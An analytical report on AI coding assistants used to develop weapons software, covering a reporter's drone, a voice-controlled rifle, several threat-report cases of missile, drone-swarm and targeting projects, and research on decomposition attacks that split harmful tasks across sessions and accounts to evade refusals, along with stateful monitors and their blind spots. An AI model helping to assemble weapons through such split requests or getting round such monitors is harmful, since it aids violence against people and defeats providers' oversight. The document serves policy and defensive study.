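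The test is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the help was. Nobody tried to build the same drone without AI, and Smith had several paid advisers, so we can't tell what the assistants added. One person's project also can't establish how often assistants refuse such work, particularly as Smith doesn't give the model versions. The flight that ended in the crash was along a preset route. He doesn't describe the drone following a moving target in the air, so the software he was most excited about may work only in bench tests.

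The crash is not very reassuring either. A drone hobbyist would probably have noticed the missing altitude before take-off, and a weapons builder is more likely to resemble a hobbyist than a reporter who was learning to solder. Smith expects later models to do better.

The article warrants some caution because it is Smith's own account, he set out to show that the task was easy, and the article credits support from the Future of Life Institute, which produced *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about swarms of killer drones. But he also reports at length that he failed at the hardware, which was not the result he wanted, and this makes the rest of his account more believable.

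### The ChatGPT rifle

An engineer who goes by STS 3D used no cover story when he built a motorised rifle that he could control with spoken orders. He connected it to OpenAI's Realtime API, a service that lets developers build voice conversations with a model into their own products. Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* describes a video of the rifle that spread in January 2025. In it, he addresses ChatGPT by name and tells it that they are under attack from two directions. The rifle swings round and fires what appear to be blanks at the walls.

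OpenAI told Tangermann that it had "proactively identified" the violation and ordered the developer to stop before the journalist got in touch. OpenAI's policies forbid customers from using its services to develop or use weapons. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* adds that the company had viewed the video, which went viral after appearing on Reddit.

Smith chose his words with care and kept going for months, while the rifle's maker put his work on the internet and lost access. This doesn't show that providers catch only people who hide nothing, because the cases differ in other ways. Smith used assistants to design and program a machine, so he would have kept all the code he had already saved even if his accounts had been closed. The rifle used OpenAI's model every time it received an order, so closing the account disabled its voice control at once.

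OpenAI also didn't explain in its statement how it found the engineer. It may have noticed the orders to open fire passing through its own service, or it may have learned of the rifle from the video, as Gizmodo's report suggests. If it relied on the video, the ban is no evidence that it could find someone who did the same thing without publicizing it. Acting before a reporter inquired was a modest achievement, because the video had already spread widely on social media.

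The ban probably did little to hinder the weapon. The model turned speech into simple directions for the machine, and Gizmodo points out that open-source models could do the same. OpenAI did not oppose all military work. The month before, it had announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of drones and missiles, on systems to defend against drone attacks. Tangermann notes that STS 3D, by contrast, seemed to have no ties to the military or to defence contractors. STS 3D had told the truth about what he was building, and OpenAI may have banned him partly because of who he was.

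## Documented cases of weapons software written with coding assistants

The public learned about Matt Smith's drone and the voice-controlled rifle because their makers wanted an audience. Most weapons builders don't want one, so the best record of what they ask coding assistants to do comes from a provider that can read their conversations. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six involved conventional weapons, a category of misuse it had not reported before. In two of the six, users bought goods, as the Moscow procurement manager did, or gathered intelligence on foreign weapons. In the other four, they used Claude to develop weapons software.

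These users worked with the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude. The US government's June 2026 order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it would not have affected any of this work.

### A missile group in northern Yemen

Of the four projects, GTG-87001's came closest to a usable weapon. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it observes abusing AI.) The group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, the ballistic missile with a range goal above 2,000 km, and a family of missiles it called R2000. One version of the R2000 included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way to its target.

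Anthropic doesn't say who the group works for. The Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) notes that the Iran-backed Houthi rebels control the area, and CNN also says Anthropic's report appears to point to them. Akash Shah's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), written for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, calls the group Houthi without qualification. That is probably right, since testing rockets in Houthi territory would be hard without Houthi consent, but the only published evidence for the link is the location.

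The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of human software engineers. It asked for guidance, navigation and control software, and for simulated flights to test it. Some of this work involved adapting an open-source autopilot. The group hid its goals and the products the software was for, and it spread the work over several sessions so that no single session revealed the whole plan.

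Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The company doesn't say how many it blocked or, more importantly, what those requests were for. The refusals would have delayed the group very little if it could reword a request and get the same code an hour later, but they may have caused the project to fail if the group never got help with a function it needed and couldn't write itself. Outsiders can tell only that the refusals did not stop the group from reaching a launch.

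Repeated refusals for missile work also give the provider a good reason to examine a user's account. In the virus case from May 2026, a blocked grant application was enough to start an investigation. Anthropic gives no dates for the Yemen group, so it's unclear whether its investigators were already watching the group when the rocket flew or found it afterwards.

Anthropic did not see the launch either. It infers that the test "appears to have failed" from the group's return to Claude within hours to work out why. The hedge is justified, because engineers also investigate tests that partly succeed. If the rocket did fail, the cause could have been the motor, a fin, a sensor or the software, and only a software fault would be evidence about the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic also doesn't report whether Claude then found the fault, guessed wrongly or refused to help, which may be the most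 important missing detail in the case.

Even so, the group's return is strong evidence that the project was real, because people who were only exploring an idea would not have a failed flight to explain. The group had a rocket and somewhere to launch it, and it went back to the assistant as it might have to an engineer on its staff.

According to the Associated Press summary, Anthropic said that the users "did not succeed" in fielding an operational device. Anthropic's own report makes the weaker claim that it has no evidence they succeeded, and describes its view of the overall programme as limited. After banning the accounts, Anthropic presumably could not see what the group built next.

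Anthropic has evidence that, before the ban, the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline, without Claude or commercial engineering environments such as MATLAB. The group can use it to keep testing changes to its software before risking another rocket. The toolkit can't write new code or explain an unexpected failure, and its accuracy depends on the data its users put into it, so the group did lose something when it was banned. It is impossible to say how much without knowing how good the toolkit is. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude helped to build the toolkit.

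For the four development cases, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as banning every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". In Yemen, however, the ban can only have shut down the part of the operation that ran on Claude. A surveillance case in the same report had a similar outcome. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, so closing the consultant's account did not stop it.

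### An anti-torpedo system on paper

GTG-17001 involved more writing than programming. A user in China was working on fire control for an anti-torpedo weapon, the software that aims the weapon and times its response. Claude drafted a specification meant to win approval from a Chinese defence manufacturer, after which the project could move on to certification and operational testing. It also produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a slide deck for executives. After each draft of the proposal, the user told Claude to play a hostile expert reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next version.

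The programming consisted of pieces of the fire-control software and a plan for testing them. Anthropic doesn't mention any hardware or any sign that the manufacturer approved the specification.

Anthropic assesses that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to sell to the Chinese navy, but says it cannot attribute the work to a specific entity. The user's claim to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector was unconvincing, because they wanted the proposal in Chinese and asked for comparisons with American anti-torpedo programmes, then for a briefing in Chinese on US Navy systems. Even if true, the claim should not have helped much, because Anthropic's usage policy prohibits weapons design and development. However, the company does not report that its safeguards blocked any of these requests.

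The paperwork in this case matters because a weapon that nobody approves doesn't get built, and engineers spend a lot of time on specifications, compliance documents and rounds of review. Anthropic says that Claude shortened this work, though it gives no estimate of the time saved.

### A drone swarm by freelancers

The Russia-based freelancers in GTG-27005 called their project "DronDoc" or "Serafim". They began in mid-May 2026 and aimed to build a swarm of one-way attack drones that could choose targets and detonate without a person approving the strike. The target categories included "person". Claude wrote and tested software to coordinate the drones, decide whether each should attack, observe or return, and steer a drone into its target. The freelancers also wanted to locate the people operating enemy drones.

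They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic reports no flight.

The freelancers reached Claude through rented servers that hid their location. Anthropic doesn't describe any civilian cover story for the drones, and one would have been hard to maintain because the project files sorted objects into "enemy" and "friendly". But of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the group, eight contained only ordinary freelance work.

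Anthropic assesses the group as a small, specialised team that did both civilian and military jobs, not as a Russian state entity. It also found that the group had ties to a regional university. The freelancers claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and two other Russian bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. They may have been exaggerating to impress a customer. If the claim is true, "freelance" describes how the state hired them more than how independent they were.

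Russia already had autonomous attack drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted examples of this drone, the V2U, found no components for communicating with a human operator. The freelancers are an example of a small team attempting something comparable with a commercial coding assistant. They did so within about three and a half months at most, since Anthropic's report covers activity only up to August.

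### Software for attacking air defences

In GTG-17002, Claude helped plan an attack, which belongs to the "target" step of the kill chain, rather than steer a weapon. A user in China had it build a suite of about 16 modules for electronic warfare, which includes jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and communications. The software estimated what the opponent's radars and missile batteries could detect, ranked them by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming flights to them over a campaign of several days.

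Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, major air bases and Patriot air-defence missile batteries. By then the suite could hardly have passed for civilian software. Anthropic doesn't describe a false story in this case either, and it says its safeguards flagged some of the content.

The project went through 12 versions, but Anthropic's account does not show that any military unit used the software. Researchers also model wars that nobody has decided to fight. Anthropic published a count of the weapons systems the user mentioned most, but cautions that it shows the user's focus, not what the user achieved. The more serious evidence is Anthropic's assessment that the user is a defence researcher with links to several Chinese institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences.

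The user also ran another AI model on an internal network and connected the suite to it. As in Yemen, something would therefore have kept working after the ban, in this case software that could still call on a model.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who, in Anthropic's assessment | Main deception described | Furthest stage described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles (GTG-87001) | A weapons engineering group in northern Yemen | Hid its goals and products | A rocket launch that apparently failed |
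| Anti-torpedo system (GTG-17001) | Someone associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer | Claimed to be a US defence supplier | A proposal, a specification and parts of the software |
| Drone swarm (GTG-27005) | Russia-based freelancers | Hid its location | Simulation, and code on real circuit boards |
| Air-defence suppression (GTG-17002) | A Chinese defence researcher | No false story described | A twelfth version of the software |

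The Yemen group came closest to using a cover story, because it hid its goals and products. Anthropic doesn't say whether the group gave a false civilian account or just didn't mention the weapons. In the other three projects, some of the material was recognisably military, and Claude still did much of the work. This may be partly because Claude never saw the material together. Anthropic says the actors in these cases split their work across many sessions to conceal its purpose, so the Taiwan targets and the radar calculations may have appeared in different sessions. But a 200-page proposal for an anti-torpedo weapon is hard to mistake for anything else, so better detection of lies would not have been enough to stop that project.

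Anthropic says it found all four cases through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. It doesn't say what prompted the investigations, whether a blocked request, a suspicious connection or an outside tip. Other providers would find that detail useful, and it would help outsiders judge whether the safeguards led investigators to these users.

Outside comment differs from Anthropic's account mainly on how skilled the users already were. Shah argues in his GNET article that the Yemen group used Claude to get around a shortage of trained engineers, which has historically kept non-state groups from building weapons such as guided rockets. He describes the case as the first public one of this size in which a non-state group used a commercial coding agent in place of engineers to increase the range and accuracy of ballistic missiles. He considers the Russian freelancers a second,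 unrelated example, and expects more groups to follow.

Anthropic, however, says that the actors in these cases already had access to, and expertise in, the weapons hardware and firmware they were working on. In the Yemen case, someone had to build the rocket, and someone had to know enough to give three Claude instances different jobs and judge the results. Both accounts could be true of that case if the group knew rockets but lacked programmers. Claude would then have filled a gap in an existing team, which is a narrower claim than the "expertise barrier" in Shah's title suggests.

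Shah's argument is weaker for the Russian group. Anthropic describes those freelancers as specialised, and they may have used Claude because it was faster or cheaper than doing the work themselves. Shah takes the facts of both cases from Anthropic's report, so his article adds an independent interpretation but does not corroborate them.

### How far to trust a company's own report

Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have historically uncovered this kind of weapons work from recovered hardware and public sources. The Houthi arsenal is a good example. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* draws on about 150 interviews and a database of more than 370 items from almost 140 interceptions of shipments to the Houthis. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, has examined some of the seized material. According to The National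 (2026), the group found electronic components made within the previous two years, a sign that the Houthis' suppliers are still getting new parts.

Outsiders can't examine the Yemen group's conversations and dispute Anthropic's findings, as a second investigator could with a seized component, though Anthropic says it shared information about the threat with public- and private-sector partners. In the same report, Anthropic published technical indicators for several hacking cases, which other security teams can look for on their own networks, but for the weapons cases it published diagrams and assessments. It had good reason to withhold the code, which would be useful to other groups, but readers can verify little of its account as a result.

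Investigators who examine a captured rocket can seldom tell who wrote its software or whether an AI model helped. Anthropic can see software being written with its models, but not any rocket that uses it. If investigators recovered a flight computer in Yemen with code that matched Anthropic's records, that would confirm much more than the hardware or the records can alone.

*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* describes how independent security researchers challenged an earlier report in which Anthropic said hackers had used Claude Code for an unprecedented automated attack. That dispute is a reason to separate what Anthropic observed in the weapons cases, such as a request to explain a failed launch, from its judgement of how important each case is, though it doesn't show that the weapons cases are wrong.

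Anthropic's descriptions differ on how successful this misuse has been. In the drone tests it published on the same day as its threat report, Anthropic writes that its investigators found real actors "successfully using models for this kind of work". The four cases in the threat report are a failed launch, a proposal, a simulated swarm and a planning tool. None includes a working weapon, so "successfully" can only mean that the users got useful software.

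Anthropic also had commercial reasons to care how the report looked. It was planning a stock market listing that autumn, and WDBO notes that the report came out two days after one of the company's researchers announced his resignation over how AI companies were behaving. A report full of caught wrongdoers makes the company look vigilant and supports its long-standing argument that AI is dangerous and needs careful developers. But the admissions that some missile requests got through and that the Yemen group kept a working toolkit are among the more believable parts of the report, because a company that only wanted to look good would have had no reason to disclose them.

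The attributions vary in strength. Anthropic states as fact that the users were in Yemen, Russia or China, but writes "we assess" when it describes their employers or their relationship to a state. It also says that it could not verify the Russian funding. News coverage tends to omit these distinctions. Three of the six weapons cases came from China, but this doesn't show that China is the main source of weapons misuse, because Anthropic chose its cases for being the "most notable and novel" and says that they aren't typical misuse.

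Nobody can calculate from this report how common such projects are, because Anthropic doesn't say how many weapons investigations it opened, how many ended with an innocent explanation, or how many smaller cases it left out.

The report can include only cases that were detected. Some customers use services with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their conversations. The platform in the virus case used such a service to hide content. Its developer also had it send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A careful weapons builder could do both. The cases in the report may therefore overrepresent people who were easy to find, and the four projects are better evidence of what users have attempted than of what the most capable users can do.

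### What other providers have reported

Anthropic's account would be easier to judge if other companies had published similar cases. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, contains no cases of weapons engineering. It covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Most of the resulting posts attracted little or no observable engagement.

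This lack of reported cases is very weak evidence that nobody uses ChatGPT for weapons. OpenAI's June report was about influence operations, so a weapons case would have been out of place even if investigators had found some. And people have used OpenAI's models in weapons projects, including Smith's drone and the voice-controlled rifle.

The difference between the two companies' reports could mean that weapons builders prefer Claude, perhaps because of its coding agent. It could equally mean that Anthropic looked harder or was more willing to publish what it found. The companies' own reports aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

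One company may also see only part of a project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a summary of its February threat report, notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. The researcher behind the Taiwan scenario did this, running a second model alongside Claude. Anthropic says it told other companies when it found that the actors in its weapons cases had also used their platforms, but it doesn't identify the companies or cases. Some of the same projects may therefore appear in the records of providers that have published nothing about them.

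## Splitting a weapons task into harmless-looking requests

An assistant may never see a whole weapons project at once, even if all of the work passes through one provider. The group in northern Yemen spread its work over several sessions to keep the assistant from seeing all of it. This technique, called decomposition, divides a task into requests that each look harmless and don't reveal the whole. Someone who uses it to hide a weapon is using a cover story by omission, and may never have to tell a lie that a provider could check.

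### A limit on each request does not limit the total

Suppose a provider could measure the harm in any request perfectly and refused every request above a limit, L. A user could still accumulate nearly n × L of harm by sending n requests, each just under the limit, and could increase the total by sending more.

That assumes harm simply adds up, but parts that do nothing alone can often work together. If a safe needs two keys, a thief gains nothing from one but can open it with both. Lowering the limit wouldn't help, since each key on its own scores zero. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a decomposition attack as a series of requests that together accomplish a harmful goal although none of them does so individually. A provider could therefore judge every request correctly and still help to build the weapon.

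The argument proves that a limit on individual requests doesn't guarantee a limit on their total, but not that every weapons project can be split into harmless-looking requests. Some parts reveal the project's purpose, as the Yemen group's 2,000 km range did.

Governments have faced the same problem with secrets. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts only if together they reveal a connection that needs protection and that they don't reveal separately. A similar condition would be useful for coding assistants, because a large amount of flight-control code may reveal only that someone is building an aircraft.

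But unlike the official, the provider doesn't have the compilation in front of it. Isak and Dressman (2026) point out in *Magnet* that only the attacker has the assembled harmful whole. The provider has to reconstruct it from whatever records it kept.

### Why engineers divide their work anyway

Good engineers also divide programs into parts. They write separate modules, agree on how the modules exchange data, and test each one before connecting it to the others. The division into guidance, navigation and control is an example. A team can then replace its navigation code without changing the code that moves the fins, and a new employee can work on one module without understanding the whole aircraft.

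Programmers also have legitimate reasons to split up their work when they use AI tools. A long project can outgrow a single conversation, as Burke's did, and a team may give different jobs to different agents, as ASCEND's did. A company may also avoid describing the whole of an unreleased product in one conversation for commercial reasons. A provider that treated many small, unexplained requests as a sign of concealment would suspect most professional programmers.

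Better evidence would be a detail that the pieces share and a civilian project would lack, such as a target location that appears in both a map file and a simulation. A monitor can find such a detail only by comparing the pieces.

Splitting a project to conceal its purpose also makes the engineering harder. Modules that pass their own tests can fail when they run together, and an assistant that has seen only one of them will have trouble explaining why. To get help, the user has to show more of the project, which may be one of the provider's better chances to notice the weapons work.

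### How much splitting helps

Researchers described the problem before agents were in wide use. Glukhov and colleagues warned in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2024) that the answers to many harmless-seeming questions could together help answer a forbidden one. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2025) that people could complete harmful tasks much more often with a combination of models than with any one of them.

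To measure the effect, researchers need tasks that a strong model can do but refuses, and that a weak model can't do. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built such a set with a method they call Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that capable models answered the same way, safety-trained Claude models refused, and weak models usually failed. This left fifty multiple-choice biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

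When asked directly, GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right, because it refused nearly all of them. The score rose to 50.6% when Brown and colleagues split the questions into harmless-looking requests, compared with 18.7% for the best jailbreak. Part of the rise is luck, since a refusal scores nothing and a guess at a multiple-choice question is sometimes right. To allow for this, they subtract the score a weak model got working alone, which was close to chance.

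Splitting helped less with models that refused less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro already answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly, and the best jailbreaks raised that score more than splitting did. A provider that improves its model's refusals therefore gives users more reason to try splitting.

Answering exam questions is very different from building something. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested agents on 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with code repositories, databases and a messaging system. The benchmark, DecompBench, covers eight categories of harm, including data theft and financial crime, but none of its tasks involves weapons. Seven agents attempted each task whole and then split into pieces, usually about six. When working on a piece, the agents had no memory of earlier ones.

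Six of the seven agents, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks were split up, these six refused at least one piece in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them, and completed 42.7% to 68.3% in full. The seventh, the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks. When agents failed at a split task, it was usually because they made a mistake operating the software, not because they refused. A competent user could presumably correct some of those mistakes.

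Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks to be divisible, so these figures don't show what share of all harmful tasks someone could split. Nor does DecompBench test a defence against splitting or count false alarms. But as a check on their material, the researchers showed each piece by itself to three classifiers, which rated about 97% of the pieces harmless. A provider that relied on such classifiers would have seen very little. (Testing is slow, too: one agent needs about 36 hours for the divided tasks.)

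Isak and Dressman separated the effect of splitting a task from the effect of the model forgetting earlier pieces. Across nine models given the same pieces, attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when the pieces came in one message, 26% when they were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when they came in separate sessions. An attempt counted as a success if it met at least half the items on a checklist. Starting new sessions thus raised the success rate more than spreading the pieces over a conversation did. Results varied widely by model, and splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the nine.

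The best evidence from real users is a surveillance case, GTG-30006, in Anthropic's threat report. An Iranian user developed malware and a phishing portal to spy on people in Iran, using free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests. Anthropic says its safeguards "performed less consistently" once the user split up the work and continued it in later, smaller sessions.

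The company gives no refusal rate for the fragmented work, so the drop could have been slight or severe. The user may also have been asking for different things by then, whereas the experiments held the task constant. Still, the effect was in the same direction as in the experiments. In another Iranian surveillance case, GTG-34007, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but the safeguards let through many requests for software to do the profiling.

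### Monitors that read more than one request

Stateful monitoring means judging a request together with earlier requests, sessions or linked accounts. Researchers have tried several versions, which differ mainly in what information they store.

Brown and colleagues began their 2025 tests with Llama Guard, a small classifier from Meta that rates one prompt at a time. They measured its AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76, though a real provider would seldom have such well-matched examples.

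The researchers then stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model read them together. This barely helped the trained Llama Guard, whose score rose from 0.76 to 0.79, but the much larger Llama 3 70B improved considerably. Stored prompts seem to help only if the model reading them is good enough to see how they are connected. False alarms also rose sharply for every detector when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history. This is realistic, since most of the Russia-based drone freelancers' accounts held only ordinary work.

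*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether a Claude model could detect attacks by reading the full history of every session. When scenarios were rewritten so that the attack was visible only across sessions, the model caught about half the share of attacks that it caught on an easier set. The full history fitted comfortably within the model's limit, so it missed evidence that it had been given. Detection fell much less with a small memory of the 50 most telling fragments. Azarafrooz, who works for a security company, used only 54 scenarios in each set and a single family of models, and presents the result as a guide to design, not a ranking of products.

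Isak and Dressman propose a monitor called Magnet, which uses expert-written lists of the components of each kind of attack. After every session, a model marks which components the assistant's answers supplied, and Magnet adds them to the user's record. It flags the user once the record covers a set share of any list. A civilian cover story would have little effect on Magnet because it doesn't use the user's stated purpose.

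For weapons software, though, the lists would be very hard to write. The list for an attack drone would have to include flight control, object tracking and timed release, and a company that delivers medicine by drone would soon have all three marked on its record. The marks never expire, so a robotics engineer's record could only grow. Isak and Dressman tested Magnet partly on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most of which presumably look nothing like aerospace engineering, so its low false-alarm rate there is weak evidence of how it would treat a drone company.

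A record of one account also helps little if the user has several. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, some of whom were on the 2025 team, built a monitor that works across accounts (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group looks suspicious enough, a model reads its most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

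The researchers tested the monitor on hacking tasks that one AI model had divided among several GPT-5.2 agents. They hid these agents' conversations among 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones. In the larger test, the monitor could catch 85% of the attacks while refusing something in 4.3% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor had to refuse something in 9% of them to catch as many attacks. Six testers with full knowledge of the system then attacked it for two months. It caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. It also caught repeated jailbreaks, because the testers reused their prompts under new names.

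Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide, and that the method's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. A large provider would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The method may also work less well on weapons projects, because it depends on the pieces of a task resembling each other. The steps of a break-in often do, but a flight simulation and a program that sorts camera images may have nothing in common except that they are for the same drone.

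The timing of a monitor's flag also matters, because a provider can't recall code it has already delivered. Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 artificial transcripts, some of them decomposition attacks within a single conversation. A flag counted as timely if it came between the assistant's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. The monitor that read the whole conversation caught nearly all the attacks, but its flags were timely in at most 16.6% of them. The best set-up gave timely flags in 49.5%.

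Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. An early flag is useful if it only prompts a closer look, but one that blocks the user will often be wrong, because much of the preparation for weapons work is the same control engineering that a survey company needs.

The table compares four of these monitors with simpler versions that judged a single message, prompt or session.

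| Study | Without wider context | With wider context | False alarms | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.86 | No single rate given | One extra model call, plus a few stored prompts per user |
| Isak and Dressman | 44.6% of attacks caught | 75.0% caught | About 4% to 5% of alerts, with or without context | Moderate; a model reads each session's answers |
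| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | 55% caught | 65.8% caught | 1.47% of harmless conversations | Almost no added delay for about 99% of requests |
| Pramod and colleagues | 78.4% caught | 95.6% caught | Up to 10% of harmless conversations | A model call for every message |

The rows aren't comparable because the tasks and the allowance for false alarms differ, but wider context helped within each row. None of these studies tests weapons engineering. The closest scenario, one of two in Isak and Dressman, is a crude incendiary device, which involves no control software. It is therefore unclear whether the gains would carry over to guidance code. Guidance code also overlaps with civilian work, which is a reason to expect more false alarms.

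### What this monitoring requires, and the objections to it

A provider can connect today's request with last month's only if it kept a record of the earlier one and knows that both requests came from the same person. Neither is certain. The Iranian user in GTG-30006 had accounts in 16 organisations, and in an influence operation in the same report, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details, devices or internet addresses, which are harder to acquire in large numbers than user names. But free accounts have no payment details, and a whole university may share an internet address.

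Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and their results show how that surveillance could affect users. Their tests included conversations in which the assistant refused at the first harmful step, so no harm followed. With most of the models they tried, even the monitors that judged the assistant's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. Some of those users would deserve a closer look, but the monitor was often reacting to a danger that the refusal had already ended.

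Monitoring across accounts is even more intrusive. A provider could send an engineer's conversation to a reviewer because it resembles strangers' requests, and the conversation may contain an employer's confidential designs. The provider could reduce this risk by storing Magnet's marks and deleting the conversations. But a record that someone has acquired most of a weapon's components is itself sensitive, and the engineer would find it hard to challenge after the conversation was deleted.

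Cost looks like a smaller obstacle, at least for automated monitoring, since the 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues sends only a small share of requests to the expensive model. It is a bigger obstacle for human review, because someone has to work out whether a flagged set of modules belongs to a missile or a research rocket, and few people can do that quickly.

Customers with zero data retention present a more basic problem, because the provider can check each request as it arrives but keeps no record of it to compare with later requests. The provider could ask these customers to accept a minimal record, such as the marks without the text, though many chose the service so that no record would exist. Exempting them altogether would leave open the gap that the platform in the virus case used.

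No provider can monitor work that goes to a competitor. Companies do exchange warnings. Anthropic, for example, found an influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about activity on its own platform. But a company has to notice something before it can warn anyone, and if a user divides a project among several companies, each may see too little to become suspicious. Sharing raw conversations between companies would address this, but it would intrude on users' privacy much more than exchanging warnings does. It would still miss anything that runs on the user's own computers, as the second model did in the Taiwan targeting case.

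## How much coding assistants can contribute to a weapon

Monitoring reduces users' privacy, and whether that is justified depends partly on how much a weapons builder gains from a coding assistant. This gain, called uplift, is the difference between what a user achieves with AI help and what the same user would have achieved without it. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of building a working guided weapon by itself and a 40% chance with an assistant. The uplift is then 30 percentage points. Uplift can also be time saved or a more accurate weapon.

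Capability is what the model can do, whoever is using it. A model could write flawless flight software and still be of almost no help to a missile manufacturer that already employs people who write it. Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* describes two engineers who needed only a few hours to build a drone that finds people and flies at them, so an assistant could have saved them a few hours at most. Matt Smith, the reporter who got similar software working in a day, might never have managed it alone, and in that case much the same code would count as a large uplift.

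The direct way to measure uplift is to give two similar groups the same task and let only one use the assistant. Anthropic tried something like this in November 2025 with Project Fetch, in which employees with no robotics training had to get a robot dog to retrieve a beach ball. Holder reports in *drone bench* that AI help made them twice as fast. This shows uplift, but on a harmless task, and people who work at an AI company are probably better than most at getting help from a model. The newer drone tests measure capability, so readers have to estimate the uplift themselves.

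### Three tests with simulated drones

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its drone results in September 2026. The team gave each model a written brief and a simulated quadcopter with a camera. The simulation included wind and imperfect sensors. The model wrote flight code, launched the drone, received records like those an engineer would collect from a test flight, and edited the code before the next launch. Each trial allowed 12 launches, or 15 in the payload task. Conditions changed slightly every time, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising one scenario.

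In the vehicle task, the drone had to fly into a vehicle the team had marked in the first camera frame. In the payload task, it had to find a target and release loads over it, and a flight succeeded if the median miss was under five metres. In the navigation task, it had to reach a series of waypoints while GPS dropped out or gave false positions. The team tested four Claude models and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which people can download and run without the developer's oversight.

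| Task and setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit a vehicle, all nine settings together | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop within 5 m of a still target | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all | 83% | 92% |
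| Drop within 5 m of a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
| Drop within 5 m of a weaving target in gusts | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Typical distance from destination when GPS drops out | 15–20 m | Just under 30 m | Just under 30 m | Over 100 m | Over 100 m |

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 and the two Mythos models can write working software for all three tasks and make it reliable on the easier to medium settings. "Reliable" overstates the results on the vehicle task, where the best model missed a moving vehicle more than half the time. The word fits the payload task better, although a drop can miss by several metres and still count as a success.

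No model consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodged the drone or stood among decoys. When the vehicle was just dull in colour, Opus 5 hit it on 8% of launches and the other models never did. In the navigation task, all the models did badly when the false GPS position drifted slowly, and none completed the hardest route.

Civilians should take less reassurance from these failures than an army should. Soldiers camouflage their vehicles and jam the signals that drones rely on. Most civilians have no jammers and park brightly coloured cars in the open, so the easiest settings may be the ones that most closely resemble an attack on civilians.

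The scores for the vehicle task also understate the quality of the final code, the only version a weapons builder would use. They count every launch, including those made while the model was still finding its mistakes. If a drone missed six times and then hit six times in a row, the model would score 50%, even though its final version had not missed.

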